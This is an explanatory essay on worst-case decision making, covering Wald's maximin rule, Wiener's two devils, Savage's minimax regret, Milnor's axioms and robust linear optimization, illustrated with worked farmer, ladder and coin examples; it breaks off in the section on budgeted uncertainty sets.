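# Treating nature as a malevolent opponent: minimax decisions, robust optimization and AI safeguards

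## Games against nature and two kinds of opponent

A decision under uncertainty is a choice whose result depends on facts unknown to the chooser. A farmer plants before the rains come, and a factory inspector passes a shipment after checking a few items. One way to choose is to assume that every option will lead to its worst possible result, and to pick the option whose worst result is best. This assumption treats the world as an enemy, and mathematicians call a decision problem written this way a game against nature. Milnor (1951) studied the axioms behind several competing criteria for playing such games in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum. Engineers have since built design methods on the same assumption, and people who build safeguards for AI systems have to decide whether it suits a system that is still changing during training.

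### Acts, states and payoffs

Much of the everyday vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, finds it in a review that Savage published in 1951, where the opening example is whether to carry an umbrella. An act is something the decision maker can choose. A state of nature is one complete way the unknown facts could be, and the decision maker has no say in it. Each act leads to some consequence in each state, and a number scores that consequence: a payoff if larger is better, a loss if smaller is better. (Savage's own measure of loss was the shortfall from the best act in the same state, which later writers call regret and which can rank the acts differently.)

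Suppose that a farmer must plant either wheat or sorghum before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet. The payoffs are invented:

| | Dry year | Wet year | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorghum | 6 | 5 | 5 |

If the farmer knew the weather, he would plant the crop with the higher payoff for that weather. If he knows only the odds, he can still choose by comparing expected payoffs. Let p be the probability of a wet year. Wheat then has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p, and sorghum 6(1 − p) + 5p, or 6 − p. If long records show one wet year in four, wheat is worth 8 on average and sorghum 5.75, so the farmer plants wheat.

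The difficulty begins when the decision maker has no probabilities for the possible states. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought this usual in statistical work, because often no probability distribution over the states exists, and where one does, the experimenter seldom knows it. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, defines the condition more strictly. In a problem of Wald's type, the decision maker knows only which states are possible, not whether any state is more likely than another.

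For that case Wald recommended the rule now known as maximin, or minimax when the numbers are losses. Under this rule, the decision maker chooses the act whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoff is 2 for wheat and 5 for sorghum, so the farmer plants sorghum. Decision theorists call that 5 the security level of sorghum.

Maximin uses no probabilities, but here it selects the same crop as a farmer would who maximized expected payoff and thought a wet year sufficiently likely. Sorghum has the higher expected payoff only if 6 − p is greater than 10 − 8p, that is, if the probability p of a wet year is above 4/7. This threshold depends on the payoff the farmer gives up by not planting wheat. If wheat paid 100 in a dry year instead of 10, maximin would still select sorghum, because the worst cases would be unchanged, but a farmer maximizing expected payoff would choose sorghum only if at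 least 97 percent sure of a wet year.

Sniedovich gives an extreme example of this, with four acts and ten states. One act has a payoff of 3 in every state. The other three have worst payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, but each averages about 450 over the ten states. Maximin selects the act with the constant payoff of 3. Sniedovich does not think this refutes the rule, because it works as its user intended, and he compares the forgone payoff to an insurance premium. The comparison is fair, though people who buy insurance usually have some idea how likely a loss is.

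### Nature as the other player

According to Giocoli, Wald was already calling minimax a reasonable way to choose in 1939, for cases where one does not take prior probabilities into account. He first described the statistician's problem as a game against nature in 1945, a year after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

The game is zero-sum and has two players. Each picks a strategy without knowing the other's, and whatever one receives, the other pays. Their interests are exactly opposed, so neither can gain by cooperating. Wald matched each part of this game to part of a statistical decision. In his example, an inspector must decide whether to accept a factory lot in which an unknown proportion of the items is defective. Nature's strategy is the true proportion, and the inspector's is a rule that fixes how many items to examine and whether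 to accept the lot on each possible result. The inspector pays nature what Wald called the risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong verdict plus the expected cost of the inspection.

A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing the probability of each option and leaving the pick to chance. When nature is the player, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the states, or a prior. This explains why maximin looked like a pessimistic belief in the farmer's case. A hostile nature would pick the prior that Wald called least favourable. In the farmer's case, that prior makes the wet year certain, and sorghum is the best reply to it.

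Wald acknowledged that one item in the correspondence did not fit. The experimenter wants to keep the risk low, but nature can hardly be said to want it high. He suggested that, since the experimenter does not know nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did want it high. Giocoli calls his defence of the rule timid, but Wald also argued that even a reader who rejected this attitude would need the theory of games, because it yields theorems about which decision rules are worth considering.

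The hedge was wise because the argument is weak. Not knowing which state holds is no evidence that the worst one does. The sorghum farmer is still guaranteed at least 5 in either kind of year, whether nature is hostile, indifferent or kind. Imagining an enemy is a way to compute that guarantee, but not a way to decide whether it is worth what the farmer gives up for it.

### Wiener's two devils

The mathematician Norbert Wiener faced both kinds of opponent. He studied nature as a scientist, and during the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft gunners, whose targets had good reason to fly unpredictably. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) described the scientist as playing against disorder and asked which of two kinds of devil disorder was.

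Wiener took the names from theology. The Manichaeans held that good and evil are two independent powers at war, while Augustine held that evil is only the absence of good. Wiener's Manichaean devil wants to win, keeps his policy secret, and changes it if we show signs of discovering it. He bluffs like a poker player because, as von Neumann had explained, a high bet from someone who never bluffs reveals a strong hand. The Augustinian devil's policy may be very hard to discover, but once we have discovered it, he will not change it merely to confuse us again.

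The two kinds of opponent call for different habits. Wiener observed that a research physicist can take as long as she likes, and nature will not learn her methods in the meantime. Failed experiments do not spoil the one that works, so the quality of her work depends on her best moments, while a chess player's depends on his worst, because an alert adversary needs only one mistake. Wiener used himself as an example, since he had done effective work in science even though carelessness kept ruining his chess.

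Wiener called it "unjustified" for the physicist to play like the chess player and guard against a deceitful nature, because where nobody is playing tricks, the effort spent guarding against them is lost to the work. He compared this policy to shadow-boxing with ghosts, and had in mind the police-minded administrators of official science in his day. He also worried about the opposite mistake, since the trustfulness that suits the study of nature makes scientists the dupes of unscrupulous people in war and politics.

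Wiener's evidence was the experience of working physicists, and he admitted that confidence in nature's straightforwardness is ultimately a kind of faith. That experience is good evidence for the laboratory, but it depends on physicists being able to try again as well as on nature's lack of malice. A farmer whom one bad harvest would bankrupt cannot try again, even if nature is not malicious. Wiener's objection therefore does not fully answer Wald, who recommended caution because the state of nature is unknown. It is just as unknown when nature is an Augustinian devil that nobody has yet figured out.

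Wiener also noticed a case that fits neither devil well. Just when medicine seems to have conquered a disease, the germ may mutate and show traits that look designed to undo the cure. The germ has no intentions, but it changes in response to what we do, which is what made the Manichaean devil so dangerous. A minefield is the reverse case. An army lays it intending to kill, but the mines then stay where they are, so a good map will always be enough to avoid them.

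Malice and responsiveness are therefore separate, and responsiveness usually matters more to someone planning a defence. Computer scientists have two terms that describe responsiveness without referring to motives. An environment is oblivious if its behaviour does not depend on what the decision maker does, as with the weather and the minefield. An adaptive opponent, such as the chess player, sees the decision maker's choices and changes its behaviour in response. The germ is also adaptive if "sees" includes natural selection, in which the drug kills the susceptible strains and the resistant ones multiply.

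### Three questions to ask of a worst-case model

Wald's game and Wiener's devils suggest three questions to ask about any worst-case model: what can the imagined opponent choose, what does it know when it chooses, and does it respond to our defences? The answers can change which act is best even when the payoffs stay the same.

**What may the opponent choose?** "The worst case" means the worst of the states that someone chose to list. If a flood year is added to the farmer's table, with a payoff of 1 for wheat and 0 for sorghum, those become the two crops' worst payoffs, and maximin selects wheat. It does so although nothing about dry or wet years has changed, and it gives the flood full weight even if floods happen only once in a thousand years. In robust optimization, the list is called the uncertainty set and is usually a continuous range of values. Sniedovich allows each act its own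 set of states, which is often realistic, since only a farmer who builds a dam has to consider that it might burst.

**What does it know when it chooses?** In von Neumann's game neither player sees the other's pick. Sniedovich describes the usual maximin problem differently: the decision maker moves first, and nature looks at the act and answers with the state that is worst for it. He gives a small table in which this matters:

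| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Act B | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If nature moves second, the decision maker should take A and expect 2. If the two sides move at the same time, no such pair of choices is stable. Against A nature prefers state 1, but in state 1 the decision maker would rather have B; against B nature prefers state 2, where A is better again. The way out of the circle is to randomize. Someone who takes A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 has an expected payoff of 2.5 in either state, which beats the 2 that A guarantees. The extra half point depends entirely on secrecy. An opponent who knows the probabilities cannot take it away, but one who sees which act the draw produced can answer that act, and then randomizing is worse than simply taking A. (In the farmer's first table the order of moves makes no difference, because a wet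 year is the worse year for both crops.)

**Does the opponent respond to our defences?** This matters mainly when we choose repeatedly, because it affects whether experience can replace the assumption of the worst. Rainfall does not depend on what a farmer plants. After thirty seasons she has a fair idea of how likely a wet year is, and if wet years are rare she can plant wheat and stop protecting against them. A fungus that lives on sorghum does respond, because it can spread once everyone switches to sorghum. Thirty harmless seasons in a district that grew mostly wheat are therefore little evidence of what will happen after the switch.

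## Wald's minimax rule and its rivals

The farmer choosing between wheat and sorghum had no data about the coming year. Wald's main achievement was to extend the worst-case choice to statisticians, who usually do have data. Like the factory inspector, his statistician chooses a decision rule before she sees any data, and the rule fixes an act for every possible result.

### Risk functions

Data depend partly on chance, so the same rule can lead to a good act on one occasion and a bad one on the next. Wald therefore judged a rule by its risk, the same expected total of loss and cost that his inspector paid to nature. A rule's risk function gives its risk in each possible state, written R(θ, δ) for rule δ in state θ.

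In one of Wald's examples, a statistician takes nine measurements that scatter around an unknown average θ with a variance of 1, and has to decide whether θ is negative. She could go by the sign of their mean or of their median. If θ is 0.5, the mean gives the wrong answer about 7 percent of the time and the median about 11 percent. The mean also does at least as well at every other value of θ, so Wald calls it uniformly better. He calls a rule admissible if no other rule is uniformly better.

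Most comparisons are harder because risk functions usually cross, with one rule better in some states and worse in others. A statistician with a prior can use it to average each risk function over the states and choose the rule with the lowest average, which is the Bayes rule for that prior. Without a prior, the statistician can choose the minimax rule, the δ that minimizes the maximum of R(θ, δ) over all θ.

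Both criteria were already in Wald's first paper on the subject, in 1939. Giocoli points out that Wald refused to assume that a prior exists, but used priors as a mathematical device for proving theorems and computing rules. His next advance came out of war work. A US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, had complained that statisticians' tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could have seen which method of firing was better. In April 1943 Wald devised a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to stop. He also applied worst-case reasoning to the length of the test. When nobody knew how often the tested hypothesis would be true, he thought it reasonable to minimize the larger of two expected numbers of observations, the number if the hypothesis was true and the number if it was false.

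Wald then introduced the game against nature in 1945. In 1947 he proved that, under general conditions, the Bayes rules form what he called a complete class, meaning that for any rule outside the class, some Bayes rule is uniformly better. In 1949 he showed that minimax rules exist under rather weak conditions. His 1950 book put these results together and added the design of the experiment to the statistician's choices.

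Wald's 1947 theorem is awkward for anyone who adopts minimax to avoid priors. If all the rules worth considering are Bayes rules, then an admissible minimax rule is also a Bayes rule, and anyone who uses it acts as if they held its prior, even if they have never examined that prior.

### The least favourable prior

A short argument shows which prior that is. Take any prior, and let B be its Bayes rule. Then for every other rule δ:

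maximum risk of δ ≥ average risk of δ ≥ average risk of B

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, and the second because B has the lowest average risk by definition. If B has the same risk in every state, its average risk equals its maximum risk, so no rule has a lower maximum risk than B. B is therefore minimax.

The prior behind B is least favourable because the statistician could use B under any other prior and have the same average risk, so her best average risk there cannot be higher. Wald turned this into a method for finding minimax rules. The statistician guesses a prior, works out its Bayes rule, and checks whether the rule's maximum risk equals its average risk under that prior. The two are equal if the risk is constant, or if the prior puts all its weight on states where the risk is highest.

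The argument so far goes from Bayes rules to minimax rules. For the converse, Wald needed von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games. By this theorem, if both players have finitely many strategies and may randomize, the lowest limit on expected loss that the statistician can guarantee equals the highest expected loss that nature can force by committing to a prior. Neither player then gains by learning the other's strategy, as long as the actual random draws stay secret.

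The theorem can fail for infinite games. In Wald's example, each player names a positive whole number, and whoever names the larger number wins 1 from the other. An opponent who knows a player's strategy, even a random one, can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Neither player can therefore guarantee anything better than a loss of 1, and there is no least favourable prior. In milder failures, the minimax rule is only the limit of a sequence of Bayes rules. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, call Wald's method completely satisfactory whenever the minimax estimate is a Bayes rule for some prior. They take a different approach to minimax problems, using a lower bound on the variance of estimates.

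### What randomizing adds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives an example in which a lottery improves the guarantee. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must name the denomination of the odd coin out, and loses 8 if he is wrong. For a fee of 1, he may first look at one coin.

A player who guesses by flipping a fair coin, without looking at any of the coins, has an expected loss of 4 in every state. Always looking at coin 1 does not help him in the worst case, because coin 1 may be the odd one, and the best expected loss he can guarantee that way is 5. If he instead chooses which coin to look at at random and names the opposite denomination, he is wrong only when he draws the odd coin, which has a probability of 1/3. His expected loss is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state.

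No plan does better. Suppose the six possible arrangements are equally probable. A player who never looks then loses 4 on average, one who looks but ignores what he sees loses 5, one who names the denomination he sees loses 6.33, and one who names the opposite loses 3.67. Equal probabilities are therefore the least favourable prior.

Under that prior, however, always looking at coin 1 and naming the opposite also has an expected loss of 3.67. A player who believes the prior gains nothing from the lottery, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of its acts and so cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The lottery protects only against the possibility that the odd coin lies where the player would have looked. Savage sees the same kind of protection in statisticians' use of random sampling.

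In many estimation problems, randomizing does not improve even the worst-case guarantee. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, showed that a statistician may ignore randomized rules whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between the estimates 0.4 and 0.6, her expected squared error is exactly 0.01 higher than if she had chosen 0.5, whatever the true value is.

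### Estimating a proportion

The same paper by Hodges and Lehmann contains the standard example of a minimax estimator, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Rubin. A statistician tosses a coin n times, sees X heads, and has to estimate p, the unknown probability of heads, with squared error as her loss. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion X/n. It is right on average, so its risk equals its variance, p(1 − p)/n. This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n).

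She can lower that peak by pulling the estimate towards 1/2. Let her give weight w to 1/2 and weight 1 − w to the sample proportion. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, writes the risk of such an estimator as its variance plus the square of its bias:

(1 − w)² p(1 − p)/n + w²(p − 1/2)²

Since (p − 1/2)² equals 1/4 − p(1 − p), the same risk is

w²/4 + p(1 − p)[(1 − w)²/n − w²]

The true p now appears only in front of the square bracket. The bracket is zero if (1 − w)/√n = w, that is, if w = 1/(√n + 1). With this weight, the estimator is

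(X + √n/2)/(n + √n)

and its risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²) for every p. It is also the Bayes rule for a particular prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to √n/2, which for large n has the shape of a bell centred on 1/2. A Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax, so the search is over.

In effect, the statistician adds √n imaginary tosses to the real ones and counts half of them as heads. With 100 real tosses she adds ten, five of them heads. If she sees 10 heads, her estimate is 15/110, or 0.136, instead of 0.10. The risks for n = 100 are:

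| True p | Risk of sample proportion | Risk of minimax estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.30 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.20 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.10 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimator lowers the maximum risk by about 17 percent, but it does worse whenever p is more than about 0.21 from one half, and at p = 0.01 its risk is about twenty times as high. It is a very poor choice for an inspector who expects a few defective items in every hundred.

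The trade-off looks even stranger with more data. For 100,000 tosses, Savage finds that the minimax estimate's advantage over the sample proportion is only about 0.6 percent at p = 1/2 and disappears once p is 0.04 away from one half. He calculates that anyone who gives a probability below 0.84 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 should prefer the sample proportion. He considers this a valid objection to minimax, which he thinks is at best a rule of thumb.

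The prior is also odd because it depends on the number of tosses, n. Its standard deviation is 0.15 for 100 tosses and 0.05 for 10,000. Nobody should become more confident that a coin is fair because she plans to toss it more often. The prior describes how an opponent would choose p to make the estimate as bad as possible, and that choice changes with the estimator's precision.

The choice of loss matters just as much. If the statistician divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that an error of a given size counts for more when p is near 0 or 1, the sample proportion has a risk of 1/n at every p and becomes the minimax estimator. Someone who dislikes the estimator in the table may therefore be objecting to squared error rather than to minimax, but to choose another loss she still has to know which errors matter most to her.

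### Four rules for the same table

Wald's rule is one of several for choosing without probabilities. Milnor compared it with three others, and a small table of payoffs separates all four:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The oldest rule, usually named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all states as equally probable and selects the act with the highest average payoff. Act 1 averages 1.25 and the others average 1, so this rule selects act 1. Wald's rule selects act 2, the only act whose worst payoff is above zero.

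The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with weight α on the best and 1 − α on the worst. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls α the coefficient of optimism. The four acts score 2α, 1, 4α and 3α, so act 3 scores highest when α is above 1/4. When α is below 1/4, act 2 scores highest, which is also the choice under Wald's rule.

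Savage's rule works with regret, the shortfall from the best payoff in the same state. The best payoffs in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1, which gives these regrets:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Act 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Act 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule selects the act with the smallest largest regret, act 4. Act 2, which Wald's rule selects, comes last. The farmer's choice changes too: planting wheat costs him at most 3 compared with the better crop for that year's weather, and planting sorghum costs him up to 4, so he plants wheat. The TU Delft slides recommend the regret rule to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions after the fact. (Savage himself disliked the word "regret", which he found too emotional.)

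### Milnor's axioms

Four rules that all sound sensible can select four different acts, so the rules themselves need comparing. Milnor listed properties one might want from any rule and checked which rules have them. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz characterized his own rule before Milnor's paper appeared, using axioms he credited to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

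Milnor's list has ten axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the acts, without cycles | None |
| Symmetry | The numbering of acts and states makes no difference | None |
| Strong domination | An act that pays more in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds in a series of tables does not reverse in their limit | None |
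| Linearity | A change in the unit or zero point of the payoffs makes no difference | None |
| Row adjunction | A new act does not change the ranking of the old ones | Regret |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state makes no difference | Wald, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of an existing state makes no difference | Laplace |
| Convexity | A fifty-fifty mixture of two equally good acts is no worse than either | Hurwicz |
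| Special row adjunction | A new act that is not better than all the old acts in any state does not change their ranking | None |

The farmer's table illustrates some of these failures. Suppose the government pays every farmer 10 in a wet year, whichever crop he grows. Wheat's worst payoff is now 10 and sorghum's is 6, so Wald's farmer switches from sorghum to wheat. This violates column linearity, because the payment gives him no reason to prefer either crop. He can reply that wet years are no longer the ones that threaten him. That is a good reply if he cares about never falling below a certain level, but a poor one if he only wants to know which crop does better.

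A farmer who follows Laplace's rule first chooses wheat, which averages 6 against sorghum's 5.5. Splitting the wet year into one with early rain and one with late rain, with the same payoffs in both, changes the averages to 4.67 for wheat and 5.33 for sorghum. The farmer then switches to sorghum, even though he has learned nothing new about the weather.

Hurwicz's rule violates convexity because it uses only the best and worst payoffs of each act. Over three states, the acts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both score α. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and scores α/2, so the rule ranks the toss below both acts.

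The minimax regret rule violates row adjunction. If the decision maker removes act 3 from Milnor's table, the best payoff in state 2 drops from 4 to 3, and acts 1 and 4 tie with a largest regret of 1. Act 4 wins outright only if act 3 is available, even though the rule does not select act 3.

A short argument proves that no rule can satisfy the whole list. With two states, symmetry makes the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good. If we copy the second state, column duplication makes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) equally good. With three states, symmetry also makes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) equally good. By row adjunction, these comparisons hold whatever other acts are available, so (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good as well. If we subtract 1 from both in state 2, as column linearity allows, (0, 0, 1) is as good as (0, 0, 0). An extra unit in state 3 is therefore worth nothing. The same must be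 true of the other two states, so (1, 1, 1) is as good as (0, 0, 0), which contradicts strong domination.

Anyone who accepts ordering, symmetry and strong domination must therefore give up row adjunction, column linearity or column duplication. The regret rule violates row adjunction, Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate column linearity, and Laplace's rule violates column duplication. Of the three, only column duplication expresses complete ignorance, since only someone who knows nothing about the probabilities of the states can be indifferent to how finely the other states are divided. A decision maker with even a rough idea of the probabilities can reasonably drop it, but she is not facing the problem Wald set out to solve.

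### Savage's objections and what regret repairs

Savage first criticized Wald's rule in his 1951 review. As Giocoli recounts, Savage called the rule ultra-pessimistic, said that nobody had ever suggested a serious justification for it, and warned that it could make a decision maker ignore any amount of evidence.

In his book, Savage turned the last charge into a story about a ladder. A man is about to use a ladder when it occurs to him that it may be defective. He can throw it away and buy a new one, or he can use it:

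| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old one | −10 | 1 |

Wald's rule tells him to buy a new ladder, which is reasonable so far. Now let someone offer him a free and excellent test, which passes a defective ladder only once in a million times. If he uses the ladder whenever it passes, his expected loss with a defective ladder is 1.000009. If he always buys a new one, his loss is exactly 1. Wald's rule compares only these two numbers and tells him to throw the ladder away whatever the test shows. (A test that never passed a defective ladder would escape the problem, because following it would never cost more than 1.)

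Hodges and Lehmann had found the same fault in a prediction problem. After n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, a forecaster states a number q for the next toss. Her loss is (1 − q)² if it lands heads and q² if it lands tails, so her expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If she always says 1/2, her expected loss is 1/4 for every p. No method can guarantee less, because with a fair coin the second term alone is 1/4. The minimax forecaster therefore says 1/2 even after 90 heads in 100 tosses.

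In both examples, one state is bad whatever the decision maker does, and that state almost entirely determines the choice under Wald's rule. Regret leaves out the part of the loss that no decision could have avoided. The man with the ladder has a regret of 9 if he uses a defective ladder and 2 if he throws away a sound one. If the test also fails sound ladders once in a million times, following it gives him an expected regret of at most 9 millionths. For the forecaster, subtracting p(1 − p) leaves only the squared error (q − p)², so she uses the minimax estimator from the proportion example and forecasts 0.864 after 90 heads.

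Savage's objection does not apply to every use of Wald's rule. In the problems that Wald considered typical, such as estimating a proportion, the best decision for each state has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same. Savage had assumed that Wald meant regret until Wald told him otherwise. In conversation, Wald treated the regret version as Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it.

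The repair is incomplete, however. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, recalls a claim that Parmigiani made in 1992, that minimax regret suffers from the same flaw. An invented medical case shows how this can happen. A patient has infection A, infection B or no infection, and the regrets are:

| | Infection A | Infection B | No infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for A | 0 | 100 | 1 |
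| Drug for B | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug for both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No treatment | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A free test shows whether the patient is infected, but not with which infection, and it is wrong one time in a million. If the doctor gives the drug for both infections only when the test is positive, her expected regret is about 1.0001 in either infected state. Giving the drug to everyone lowers it to 1. Under minimax regret, she should therefore ignore the test and give every healthy patient a drug they do not need.

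The least favourable prior here gives each infection a probability of one half, and under that prior a negative result is always a mistake. The man with the ladder had the same difficulty, because under his least favourable prior the ladder was certain to be defective. Using regret helps when all the acts share the same loss, but not when the test cannot distinguish the states that cause the most regret.

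### What regret costs

Regret measures each act against the best act available, so the ranking depends on what else is available. Suppose that the farmer, who by the regret rule was about to plant wheat, hears that he could also plant rice:

| | Dry year | Wet year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Sorghum | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Rice | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The farmer does not plant rice, which has the largest regret of the three crops. But he switches from wheat to sorghum, because in a wet year wheat now falls 6 short of the best crop instead of 3. Adding rice also changes the choice of a farmer who may draw lots. He plants wheat with probability 4/7 before he hears of rice and sorghum with probability 6/7 afterwards.

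Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will take a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. Savage agreed that such a rule cannot be selecting the best act, but he defended it by saying that nobody had claimed it did. He added that a consistent idea of the best act requires something close to personal probabilities, which the users of minimax were trying to do without.

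The defence is stronger when the chooser is a group. Savage imagined people who want the same things but disagree about the probabilities, like the members of a jury. The group can work out how far each act falls short of the best act in each member's opinion, then adopt the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might switch to duck on learning that goose is also available, because the new option changes how much some members would give up by accepting chicken or duck. Savage admitted that under this method one eccentric counts for as much as a hundred people who agree, and that members can gain by lying about their opinions.

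The minimax regret rule also gives the decision maker no way to use what she plainly knows. Savage's example is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and losing causes a regret of 1, and so does refusing a bet that would have won. The minimax choice is to decide by tossing a fair coin, though almost anyone at the time would have bet confidently against obsolescence. A manufacturer of paper napkins who does not know how the public will react to lower quality has a similar problem. Savage thought the rule would drive him out of business if he counted every possible reaction as a state. In practice, he estimates the public's reaction by judgment and uses minimax only for sampling his product.

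Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". Savage's preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the older statistics. His judgment is fair if minimax is measured against his earlier hope that it would provide an almost universal way to act without a prior.

In 1954, however, Savage had also described a smaller use for the rule that does not depend on that hope. When an adviser recommends a different act, citing long experience or a tip from his broker, a person following minimax can reply that his own choice can lose at most a certain small amount, and that the adviser cannot promise the same. Savage found this reply convincing if the guaranteed maximum is small, the other act could lose far more, and the states in which it would do so are more than barely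 credible.

He thought such cases were common in statistics because evidence often costs little compared with what depends on it. An observation costs no more when the stakes are high, so a moderately priced experiment can then reduce the worst expected loss to a level that hardly anyone minds. But evidence also narrows the difference between sensible rules. With 100,000 tosses of the coin, the usual estimate, the sample proportion, has a worst risk less than 1 percent above the minimax value.

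## Robust optimization with bounded errors

Robust optimization applies Wald's worst-case choice to planning with numbers that are slightly wrong. A statistician can often reduce the worst case by collecting more data, but a planner who has to allocate water or order steel today must use the numbers available. The planner states how wrong each number could be and accepts only plans that satisfy every constraint for all errors within those bounds.

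### Constraints that must hold for every value

Many planning problems take the form of a linear program. The planner chooses some quantities to minimize a cost or maximize a profit, and both the objective and the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. Suppose that the farmer has 120 units of irrigation water, and that a hectare of wheat needs 4 units and a hectare of sorghum 2. If he plants x hectares of wheat and y of sorghum, his limit is

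4x + 2y ≤ 120

Twenty hectares of each crop use exactly 120 units. If either crop's need could turn out 0.5 higher or lower, this plan may run out of water. The robust version of the limit is

ax + by ≤ 120 for every a from 3.5 to 4.5 and every b from 1.5 to 2.5

The uncertainty set here is the rectangle of possible pairs (a, b), and each of its infinitely many pairs imposes a constraint. Because areas cannot be negative, the highest needs are always the worst case, so the single constraint 4.5x + 2.5y ≤ 120 implies all the others. The farmer can now plant only about 17 hectares of each crop.

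In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) use the term "robust counterpart" for the problem with every constraint rewritten in this way. The same method applies to an uncertain objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) had already proposed judging a plan by its worst objective value over the uncertainty set.

The robust counterpart is Wald's maximin rule in different notation. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, proves this by giving a plan its ordinary payoff in every state where it meets the constraints and a payoff of minus infinity otherwise. A plan that violates a constraint in any state in the uncertainty set then has a worst-case payoff of minus infinity, so maximin selects the best of the plans that meet the constraints in every state.

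A payoff of minus infinity for violating a constraint suits a bridge better than it suits the farmer, who could perhaps buy one more unit of water from a neighbour. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider hard constraints, which must hold whatever the data turn out to be. Where a small violation costs only a little money, the robust counterpart overstates the damage, whatever bounds are placed on the errors.

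The method is also cautious because it checks each constraint against its own worst case. The farmer might need more water in hot years and more storage in cold ones. The robust plan must then have enough water for the hottest year and enough storage for the coldest, even though no year is both.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

With many uncertain coefficients, the shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size. Take a constraint

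a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

in which each coefficient aⱼ can differ from its expected value by at most dⱼ. A plan is safe if its expected total leaves enough room below b for the worst combined error. This room is the plan's reserve.

In a box, all the coefficients can take their worst values at once, as in the farmer's rectangle, so the reserve is the sum of all the terms dⱼ|xⱼ|. A. L. Soyster studied linear programs with this uncertainty in 1973. His approach protects completely against errors within the bounds, and the robust counterpart is still a linear program.

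Ben-Tal and Nemirovski considered the box too conservative for random errors, which are very unlikely to all go the wrong way at once. They proposed an ellipsoid, which leaves out the corners of the box. Its reserve is

Ω × √(d₁²x₁² + … + dₙ²xₙ²)

where the planner chooses the safety parameter Ω. The square root works like the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors, so Ω counts roughly how many standard deviations the plan can withstand. If the errors are normally distributed and the square root is their actual standard deviation, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), and an Ω of 5.24 brings it down to about one in a million.

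Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), chose a set that keeps the problem linear. The imagined opponent can push at most Γ coefficients to their worst values, so the reserve is the sum of the Γ largest terms dⱼ|xⱼ|. If Γ is not a whole number, one further coefficient may move part of the way. Setting Γ to 0 gives no protection, and setting it to n gives Soyster's box.

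### How duality removes the opponent

The budget creates a difficulty that the farmer did not have, because the Γ coefficients that do the most damage depend on the plan, which the solver has not found yet. Listing every group is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to pick 30 coefficients out of 100.

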